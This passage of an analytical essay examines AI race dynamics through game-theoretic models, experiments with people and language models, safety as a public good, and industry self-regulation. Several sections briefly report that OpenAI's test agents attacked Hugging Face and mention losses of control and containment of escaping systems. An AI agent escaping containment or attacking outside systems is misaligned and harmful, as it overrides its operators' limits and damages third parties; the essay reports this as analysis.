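In the first table, A's expected gain from choosing care over rushing is p(3 − 4) + (1 − p)(0 − 1) = −1 for every value of p. A therefore does better by rushing, however much it trusts B to be careful. Trust matters only if something else makes care the better response to at least one of B's choices. A disaster that harms both companies does this by reducing the reward for rushing alone from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 that A gets when both are careful. But it also leaves a careful company more exposed, because that company now suffers from its rival's disaster as well as losing the market.

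### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its system causes no disaster.

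A team benefits most if it wins safely, less if a rival wins safely, and not at all if there is a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors use "enmity" to describe how much less a team benefits when a rival wins safely than when it does so itself. They find that additional teams and greater enmity can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, information about how capable the teams are can also increase it.

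Knowing more about each other's capabilities can make a race between two teams more dangerous. In a simple model, a team gets nothing when its rival wins, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, each does best by choosing a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker team has nothing to lose by cutting its safety to zero. The stronger team can then stay ahead only if its safety level is no higher than its lead in capability. That lead averages one third, so the average probability of disaster rises to 67 per cent. The risk is higher because teams that know they are almost level also know that a small cut in safety could decide the race, while teams without that knowledge expect luck to settle much of it.

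This does not count against every kind of openness. The teams learn how close their rivals are, not how careful they are. They also choose only once, so no team can respond when another speeds up.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

AI companies can watch one another and change course. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can do the same.

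1. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0, which is a pause, and 1, which is racing. Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. A safety threshold rises at a constant rate g, which is faster than a pause and slower than racing. It represents progress in safety research or in the preparedness of institutions.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a hazard, meaning a chance of disaster per unit of time. The hazard can grow as the gap above the threshold widens. A disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms.
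4. Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both profit when they advance together.

The firms can race all the time or follow what Fudenberg and Koh call the pacing profile. Pacing firms advance at speed g and run no risk when they are level with each other and with the threshold. A firm that has fallen behind races to catch up. A firm that is ahead may race a little further but then waits for its rival or the threshold to catch up, unless it is so far above the threshold that waiting is not worthwhile.

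A simplified case illustrates the firms' trade-off. Suppose that time is measured in years and that both firms start at the threshold with profits of 1 a year. They discount the future at r = 0.2, the threshold rises at g = 0.5, and profits grow at a = α − β = 0.1 when both race. The hazard is a constant h whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold.

If both firms pace, their profits grow at only ga = 0.05, but nothing interrupts them, so pacing is worth 1/(r − ga) = 1/0.15 = 6.67 to each firm. If both race, profits grow twice as fast but may end at any time, so racing is worth 1/(r − a + h). This is 8.33 at h = 0.02, where both firms prefer to race, and 5.56 at h = 0.08, where both prefer to pace. Racing and pacing are worth the same at h = 0.05.

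At a hazard of 0.05, the probability of a disaster within ten years is about 39 per cent. In this model, firms facing a hazard just below that would still race, because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted some of the losses to society.

Each firm controls only its own speed, so the values of the two joint paths are not enough to predict what the firms will do. In general there are three regions, and the last column gives their boundaries for this example with α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither firm can gain by changing only its own strategy.

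| Hazard | Which profile is an equilibrium | Range in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.05 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 0.15 |

At h = 0.08 the firms are in the middle region, where both would rather pace but racing is still an equilibrium. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a short period of safety, then loses its lead and ends up in the same race. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that always races earns 0.3396 times its initial profit if it slows down first, and 0.3448 times if it races at once. That gain of about 1.5 per cent is enough to keep the leader racing.

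The middle region is an assurance problem. Its width is (1 − g)β, so it is wide when a rival's progress does a firm a lot of damage. If β were zero, the region would vanish, and two firms that both preferred to pace would do so.

The top region is a partial answer to Tan. The leader's capability sets the level of danger, so a leader that holds back reduces the risk for as long as it stays ahead. If the hazard is high enough, this period of lower risk is worth having even if its rival never stops racing.

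Faster safety progress also favours pacing, because pacing firms can then grow faster without taking risks. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the worked example, the value of pacing rises from 6.67 to 8.33, which equals the value of racing at a hazard of 0.02. Safety research can therefore reduce what firms give up by showing restraint, as well as making systems safer. But it does not guarantee restraint, because when the hazard grows in proportion to the gap, racing is still an equilibrium at some levels of risk even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can race.

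### Hidden progress

In the basic model, each firm sees its rival's capability at once, but real companies use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay of length L between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that secretly starts racing can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. By then, the rival cannot take that lead away by racing in response.

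Joint pacing fails under a low hazard, however short the delay, and can survive any delay under a high one. In between, it survives only if the delay is within a limit. For the example with h = 0.08, α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, the formula gives a limit of about 2.2 years. If competition is fiercer, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.8, joint profit growth is the same but the limit falls to just under six months. An evaluator inside the company who reports on unreleased models could shorten the delay and so make pacing possible in more cases.

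This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, in which information about capability increases the danger, but the teams in that model cannot respond to what they learn. When firms can respond, visibility discourages cheating because a rival will soon notice it. Publishing a snapshot of who is ahead and then leaving the companies to make one final decision would be risky. Continuous monitoring that allows each company to react is more promising.

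The model makes several generous assumptions. Both firms know where the safety threshold is and how great the hazard is, whereas actual developers disagree about both. The threshold rises by itself, so neither firm has to decide how much to spend on safety. In the version with a delay, an AI model poses no danger until its release, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The numbers in the examples therefore illustrate the argument and do not predict how long any real company could keep a secret.

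### Races in the laboratory

Models show what rational firms would do under stated assumptions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

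The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but a winner who had made them could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. Losers did not face this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

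The results supported neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance. People did not play more safely at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, and their general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices. Among the 338 people in the main analysis, the average rate of unsafe choices from the second round on was 64 per cent in the group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent and 56 per cent in each of the other groups. The researchers added the 10 per cent group later, and about 69 per cent of its members were South African, compared with 23 per cent in the 60 per cent group.

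The prize makes it tempting to choose unsafe development more than half the time, even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, two players who are always safe tie and earn 59 each. If one player makes a single unsafe choice and the other does not respond, the first player wins outright with a setback risk of only 10 per cent, and can expect about 99. If both are always unsafe, each can expect about 7.

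In one of the simpler analyses, a player's odds of choosing unsafe development were more than twice as high if the opponent had just made the same choice. This is the most robust result, and it is what one would expect from people who are careful only when others are.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe choices, as the paper's title claims, is weaker. In the fullest analysis, when both players had just chosen safe development, the one further behind was more likely to choose unsafe development next. The effect was barely statistically significant and lost significance when the researchers left out players' first-round choices. In a simpler version of the analysis, the effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all these later findings as exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal.

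The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every participant had a competitor. Showing that would require a comparison group whose members developed the technology alone. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not include the shared disaster on which the assurance problem depends.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026). Over the first five rounds, the models chose unsafe development between 17 per cent (GPT-5-nano) and 83 per cent (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose it 33 per cent of the time, and the human players 56 per cent. People also varied much more among themselves than copies of any one model did.

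These rates probably do not reflect strategic thinking. Pham and colleagues ran their main comprehension test on a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent of the time. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points in the models tested for this. The study is useful mainly as a warning against using language models to stand in for companies in simulated races.

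### Reasons for a company to be careful anyway

Competition can also reward caution. Amodei has long argued that a careful company can start a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

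In the two-company example, this moves some amount of value, b, from a company that rushes to a careful rival. A company that rushes alone then gets 4 − b, and its careful rival gets b instead of 0. If b is greater than 1, being careful is the better choice whatever the other company does. Recruits and customers could in principle have the same effect as a fine, without a law.

It is unclear whether b is that large. Amodei's evidence is his own experience, without figures, and his account flatters the company he runs. The effect also depends on people recognising care. An experienced researcher choosing between job offers can probably do this better than a customer can, so the pressure is likely to be strongest for practices that researchers can see. Amodei accepts that a commercial race to the bottom is "very real". He also acknowledges a tension in his strategy, since a company has more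 influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading speeds up the whole field.

The first-mover advantage may be smaller than developers suppose. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for clearer regulations. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these benefits often outweigh those of being first, and they say their own paper analyzes the more pessimistic case. If rushing alone earned a company less than 3 in the first table, two careful companies would have no reason to start rushing. But developers can still start a race if they mistakenly believe that the first company will win.

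AI companies may be competing to stay ahead indefinitely, with no single invention that ends the race. According to Askell and colleagues, the pressure to hurry is still strong when the leading companies are close together. A company with a large lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. An endless race also gives companies time to respond to one another, which is what allows the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model to sustain pacing.

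Automated AI research could take that time away. Rodriguez points out that a company that pauses for a month today gives its competitors about a month's advantage. If a competitor's AI systems could do all of its research, they might make several months' progress in the same time and keep accelerating. A company that paused alone would then fall much further behind than it would now, and a rival that rushed ahead might build a lead that nobody could close.

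## Safety as a public good

The third premise of the argument is that much of what protects people from AI is a public good, meaning that it benefits people who paid nothing towards it as much as those who paid. If so, companies will spend too little on protection even when they have no close rival. But "AI safety" covers things as different as a published paper and a data centre, and only some of them are public goods.

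### Sorting the goods

A public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that use does not deplete. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, an Oxford-led 2025 paper by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, also describes the three other kinds of good that these two tests distinguish. An owner can keep others from using a private good, such as oil, and use depletes it. A club good, such as a satellite network, is open only to members, but an additional member leaves no less for the rest. A common good, such as fish in the open ocean, is open to everyone, but each catch leaves fewer for others.

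| What protects people | Can an owner keep others out? | Does use diminish it? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | No | No | Public |
| Test methods | Until publication | No, though test questions lose value once models have trained on them | Club, then public |
| Knowledge of incidents | Until disclosure | No | Club, then public |
| The software behind a company's safeguards | Yes | No | Club |
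| The protection those safeguards give bystanders | No | No | Public |
| Expert staff | Yes | Yes | Private |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private |

Blomquist and colleagues class expert staff, computing power and research money as private goods, and find that the knowledge these inputs produce is often a public good. The premise is therefore true of most results of safety work, but not of the inputs. Some results are public only because somebody chose to publish them. A company can keep a test method or an incident secret, as California alleges OpenAI did with many of its losses of control. Secrecy gives the company an advantage over its rivals, and so some reason to pay for the work, but it deprives everyone else of knowledge that would have cost almost nothing to share.

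Public confidence in AI is closer to a common good. Every company relies on it, none can exclude the others from it, and an accident at one company can deplete it for all of them.

Calling safety a public good can also do harm. Blomquist and colleagues warn that companies may invest less in research if others expect them to pay for it and give away the results. They also worry that the few developers and states with the most power to act will feel less responsible if the whole world shares the responsibility.

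### What competitors can share

In May 2026 more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to a meeting in Singapore on priorities for safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, along with academics and officials from government safety institutes. In their consensus, they identified "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by working together, and compared these to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share while competing for the same customers.

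The areas include methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities, the thresholds at which a risk becomes unacceptable, shared reporting of incidents, and common protocols for identifying AI agents. They also include hardware that would let a company prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its trade secrets. None of these makes a chatbot more attractive to customers, so a company loses little by sharing them. However, the contributors did not all agree on which research should come first, and it is much easier for a company to sign up to a list than to hand over results.

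Other safety work is harder to share because it also makes models more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model less likely to produce harmful answers and also a better product. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can separate some safety work from capabilities fairly cleanly, such as shutdown mechanisms, plans for responding to incidents, and tools that detect harmful content. Research on alignment, on reliability and on supervising highly capable systems is more closely tied to capabilities. The overlap also lets a company describe ordinary product development as safety work.

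Entanglement makes such research more likely to be funded, since a company can recover part of the cost through a better product. But it also gives the company a reason to keep the results secret, and publishing them may speed up the race.

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine a harder case, cooperation between hostile states, in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They conclude that verification methods and shared protocols may be particularly suitable, but they are more wary of evaluations for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, which can expose information that matters to national security. The Singapore list includes dangerous-capability evaluations without separating out the sensitive ones as sharply. Developers could probably share a test's design and the score that should cause alarm while keeping the most sensitive questions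 private.

### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Public goods also differ in how individual contributions combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew the distinction in a 1983 paper, and Scott Barrett later applied it to global problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Some goods, such as lower greenhouse gas emissions, depend on the sum of everyone's efforts. A best-shot good depends only on whoever does the most. For example, one country could protect everybody by deflecting an asteroid. A weakest-link good depends on whoever does the least. Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and the island floods if any stretch is too low.

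Suppose three companies put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety.

| Kind of good | Protection for everyone | If the company at 2 adds one unit | If the company at 9 adds one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If safety is a weakest-link good, it depends on the least careful company, so giving extra money to the most careful one does not improve it. Pressure on the least careful company does not help if safety is a best-shot good, because the level of safety then depends on the single best effort.

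The number of flaws found in existing models depends mainly on the combined effort of everyone looking for them. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, far more than any single team was likely to find. To see why such work is underfunded, suppose that a unit of it costs $3 and is worth $1 to each of five companies. It is worth $5 in total, but any company that pays for it alone loses $2. A government can fund the work from taxes or require every developer to contribute.

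A workable way to prove mathematically that an AI system meets its safety specification would be a best-shot good, because once one team found it, the others could copy it. Blomquist and colleagues suggest concentrating resources on problems like this and making sure everyone can use the solution. But nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, so a funder should back several. If ten teams each have an independent 5 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40 per cent. Governments and foundations are natural funders because they do not need to sell the result.

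Guarding the weights of models that could help someone carry out a serious attack is an example of a weakest-link good. If several companies hold equally dangerous models, a thief needs to rob only the one with the worst security. Suppose there are five such companies, and good security at all five is worth 4 to each and costs each 3. If the other four do their part, a company that skips its share saves 3 but loses the 4, as does everyone else, so it has no reason to free-ride. Each company needs only to be confident that the others will do their part, which makes this an assurance problem.

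Problems arise when the companies value the protection differently. If one values it at only 2, it will not spend 3 on it, and the other four's spending is wasted. Those four would do better to pay the missing 1 between them, or to support a law that sets a minimum for all five. Blomquist and colleagues apply the same reasoning to countries, and recommend building basic safety and monitoring capacity wherever anyone develops or deploys AI.

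The same precaution can be a different kind of public good depending on the danger. Containing test agents is a sum good where the danger is break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because each careful laboratory reduces the number of break-ins. If a single escaped system could cause a global disaster, containment would be a weakest-link good.

Inventing a safeguard also does not ensure that everyone will use it. The Singapore contributors found that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives had not been enough to make developers use them. More research would not have made OpenAI apply its existing safeguards to the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

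### When one party pays for everyone

Olson noticed that a group can sometimes get a public good without any cooperation. If one member gains more from the good than its full cost, that member will pay for it and the others can enjoy it free. He called a group with such a member "privileged". In the flaw-finding example, if one of the five companies valued a unit at 4 instead of 1, it would pay the full cost of 3 by itself.

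The large company would also stop buying too soon. Suppose a second unit is worth only 2 to this company and still 1 to each of the others. The unit would be worth 6 to the group and cost 3, but the large company will not pay 3 for something worth 2 to it. A privileged group therefore gets some of the good, but usually less than it should.

The largest developers partly fit this description. They have the most to lose if an accident frightens customers away from AI, and they can spread the cost of research over a very large user base. But a discovery that helps their competitors equally does not extend their lead. This matters less to a company that supplies the whole industry. Nvidia sells chips to competing developers, so it gains from public confidence in AI whichever of them is ahead. This may be one reason it pledged $250 million of computing to British safety research in October 2026.

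Large states are better candidates to provide safety, since a disaster would harm their own populations and they can raise taxes. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply some safety for the world while pursuing their own interests, for instance by enforcing standards that suit them. They add that uncoordinated decisions by these states could intensify the AI race.

Even a very rich state cannot supply a weakest-link good alone. It has to raise the level of others' efforts, and sometimes it gains enough to do so at its own expense. Bucknall and colleagues cite an example from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

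### Who pays in practice

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds alignment research with money from governments, philanthropists and companies. It began in 2025 and awarded its first grants in February 2026. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it had more than £27 million for about 60 projects in eight countries, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, and Canadian and Australian public bodies also support it. So competitors sometimes pay into a common fund, at least when a government runs it and their contributions are small compared with their other spending.

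Demand far exceeded the available funding. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, so roughly one in thirteen succeeded. Some of the rejected applications were no doubt weak, but it is hard to believe that all of them were. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. By August, applications had closed, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year, though it still expected to offer other academic grants. For researchers deciding whether to build a career in the field, this uncertainty may matter as much as the size of a grant.

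Philanthropic foundations pay for much of the independent work. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan forecasts that the next wave of philanthropic money will be $40 billion a year, but says that it depends on two stock market listings. This would tie funding for safety research to the fortunes of the companies that researchers may need to criticise.

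Company money comes in several forms.

- **Computing power.** The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* says that Nvidia's contribution will arrive as $50 million of computing a year for five years. Academic groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London are among the recipients. Computing is a private good that universities struggle to afford, so the gift meets a real need, though $250 million of computing is not the same as $250 million in cash.
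- **Shares.** On 18 October 2026 Anthropic said it would commit 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund. *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* (2026) lists possible uses, including donations to non-profits, payments to particular groups of people and help with AI's effects on jobs. It does not mention a fixed share for safety research.
- **Small targeted grants.** In November 2026 OpenAI pledged $2 million to a research network on AI and children. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* says the money will support shared tools for measuring risks and opportunities.

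The OpenAI Foundation has also made "AI resilience", meaning technical work to reduce AI's risks and increase its benefits, one of its three priority programmes.

Adding these sums together would not give a meaningful total, because they mix cash already awarded with shares of changing value and computing that will arrive over several years. Dividing them by worldwide investment in AI would not give a fair comparison either, because much of that investment builds data centres that serve customers, and the list leaves out what companies spend on safety internally. The Singapore contributors judged that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts. That is very likely true, but the size of the gap cannot be calculated from the public figures above.

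### Ten developers and one release

Independent attempts are valuable in research because only one has to succeed, but when several developers separately decide whether to release a dangerous model, a mistake by any one of them is enough for it to be released.

Suppose ten developers each have a model whose weights nobody should release, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging its model safe and publishing the weights. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. There is therefore about a 40 per cent chance that at least one releases its model, even though every developer means well and has a 95 per cent chance of being right.

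*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named this effect. In its model, any of several parties can take a step that affects everyone, and each does so if it thinks the step would do more good than harm. Each party's estimate of the step's value is the true value plus a random error. If p is the chance that the error makes a harmful step look beneficial, the chance that at least one of N parties takes it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic party therefore decides for all of them, and it is likely to be more optimistic when there are more parties.

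One historical case resembles the release of a model. Until the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked out the mechanism. They published it because they believed that secrecy was doing more harm than publication would, and their decision alone was enough to end the secrecy that the governments had maintained.

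Bostrom and colleagues propose that well-meaning parties should make themselves less likely to act alone. They can share their evidence, defer to a law or an institution, or hold a vote. A party that cannot consult the others can still require stronger evidence before it acts. In one version of the model, a party that is the only one able to act should go ahead if it estimates the action's value to be above zero, but if four parties are able to act, each should wait until its estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

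Consulting others helps only if they make different mistakes. The table shows the chance of a wrongful release by the ten developers under three rules. In the middle row, all ten share one judgement half the time and judge independently the other half.

| How the judgements are related | Any developer may release | Two must think it safe | Six must think it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40% | 9% | Below 0.001% |
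| Identical half of the time | 23% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Always identical | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the developers always agree, their ten judgements amount to one, so there is no curse, but a vote achieves nothing either. Developers that rely on the same published tests are probably somewhere between full agreement and independence. If those tests all miss the same danger, the 5 per cent is too low, and every developer may make the same mistake. A useful second opinion therefore has to come from someone who tests differently.

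### When restraint is the mistake

The same arithmetic applies when every developer has a veto. If a beneficial release needed the consent of all ten developers, and each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, at least one would block it about 40 per cent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse, and cite the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council. A majority rule guards against both mistaken releases and mistaken vetoes.

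Too much restraint is also the greater worry where people already face other pressures to stay silent. A company with an embarrassing failure has commercial and legal reasons to hide it. An employee who reports the failure acts alone, against the judgement of most colleagues, and may well be doing the public a service. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. They acknowledge that history does not clearly favour conformity, since much progress came from people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, goes further by arguing that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply to this kind of argument that people may remember the successes better than the failures, but neither side has counted them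 systematically.

This history supports much of the case for releasing model weights openly. The curse applies only to releases that do more harm than good, and most models are not dangerous enough for that. When a model is beneficial, having many developers who can each release it is an advantage, because a few overcautious ones cannot keep it from everyone else. Published weights are also close to a public good. Researchers can study them without the developer's permission and check safety claims that outsiders would otherwise have to take on trust. Defenders can use them when commercial models refuse to help, as Hugging Face did during the July attack. If weights stay private, a few companies decide who may use a powerful technology and for what.

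Withholding a model may also achieve little more than a delay, since another developer may soon release a similar one. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open models are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones, depending on the ability.

A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to fix the weaknesses that a new model can exploit. A developer that holds a model back too cautiously can publish it next year, but one that releases the weights too early cannot recall them after thousands of people have downloaded them. This difference matters little for most models, and open release is a reasonable default for them. It matters a great deal for a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, even after attempts to remove that ability. The developer most confident that such a model is safe should not be the only one to decide whether to release it.

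## Whether companies can bind themselves

The argument's fourth premise is that agreements among the companies do not reliably hold by themselves. This is disputable, because firms in at least one dangerous industry have policed one another for decades. AI companies have also been making joint safety promises since 2023, so they now have their own record.

### What makes a promise credible

A credible commitment is a promise that others can believe even though the company making it may later be tempted to break it. In the strict sense, a promise is credible only if outsiders can observe whether the company is keeping it, the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and it does not depend on what rivals do. The last requirement matters because a company that wants to escape a promise can usually find a rival that is behaving worse.

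One company's credible, unconditional commitment to be careful can solve an assurance problem, but in a strict collective action problem it only hurts the company that makes it. In the example of companies A and B, suppose A makes it impossible for itself to rush. If a disaster would hurt both companies, which makes this an assurance problem, B earns 3 by being careful and only 2 by rushing, so B is careful too. If a disaster would hurt only bystanders, which makes it a strict collective action problem, B earns 4 by rushing and 3 by being careful, so B rushes and takes the market from A.

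In that second situation, A would do better to promise to match whatever B does. If B believed this, it would compare 3 (both careful) with 1 (both rushing) and choose to be careful. But A could then earn 4 by breaking its word, so B has no reason to believe the promise unless somebody can check what A does and punish it for cheating. Conditional promises can be useful, but someone outside the company has to enforce them and judge whether the condition is met.

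### Ostrom's conditions

The best-known evidence that groups can govern themselves comes from the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations with others that had failed. She identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Three of them are especially useful for judging an industry.

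1. Membership is clear, so everyone knows who must follow the rules.
2. Somebody monitors the members and is accountable to them.
3. Sanctions are graduated, starting small and rising for repeated or serious offences.

Farmers around Valencia in Spain have shared irrigation canals for centuries. Guards patrol the canals, a water court meets every week, and the fines are usually small. The offender and the neighbours can see from even a small fine that somebody is watching. A group whose only sanction is expulsion will hesitate to use it, and an expelled member no longer has to follow the rules.

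### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and its American trade association responded a few years later with a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Members reported their own progress, and in the programme's first decade no outsider had to check the reports.

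In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies in the programme improved faster than companies outside it. They followed about 3,600 American chemical facilities belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions figures that federal law required facilities to publish. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

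Members did not improve faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers could use the programme's good name as cover because it had no explicit sanctions. The association could in theory expel members, but it had not expelled any for breaking the codes.

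The comparison does not prove that the programme made anyone worse, since companies that chose to join may have differed in ways the data did not capture. Later findings are also more mixed. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found in 2013 that members' plants polluted more than comparable non-member plants, but a companion study found that members had fewer accidents. Self-regulation apparently worked better where companies already had their own reason to improve. An accident can shut a plant and injure its workers, so the company bears much of the harm itself, whereas most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people.

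### The nuclear operators' institute

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the operators' belief that one more serious accident, at any company's plant, could end nuclear power in the United States.

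Every company that operates a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to INPO. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies visits each plant, spends days watching people work, and grades the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers.

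Operators face financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. Operators are also financially liable for one another's mistakes, because the federal Price-Anderson Act requires every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees gives the example of Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO had criticised the management for years with little effect. In 1987 the Commission shut the plant after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing letter about its management, and the company's top executives soon left. Peer pressure achieved a great deal at most plants, but at Peach Bottom INPO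 prevailed only after the regulator had acted.

Most observers consider INPO a success, and plant performance improved markedly in the 1980s, although the Commission was also tightening its own rules at the time. But neither INPO nor the Commission noticed that acid was eating a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers discovered it in 2002.

INPO's members had an advantage that AI companies lack. Most were regional monopolies when they founded it, so a company that taught another how to run a reactor safely lost no customers. In terms of the two-company example, they shared a large downside and had almost nothing to gain by rushing alone.

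| Condition | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | AI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | Yes, but companies could stay outside | Yes, every nuclear operator | Partly: several overlapping lists of signatories |
| Monitoring | Members' own reports | Regular inspection by peers | Partly: outside evaluators, by invitation |
| Graduated sanctions | None in practice | Grades, premiums, pressure on directors, then the regulator | None, apart from bad publicity |

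### What AI companies promised before the summer of 2026

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and labelling AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

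A low score may reflect secrecy rather than neglect, especially on security, where a company has good reason not to publish its defences. Even then, the company's promise does not reassure rivals, because nobody outside can check whether it is being kept.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by early 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. By the end of 2025, the number of signatories had risen to twenty, and METR counted twelve companies that had published such policies. The Seoul promise is worded as unconditional, but each company chooses its own thresholds and decides whether its model has crossed them.

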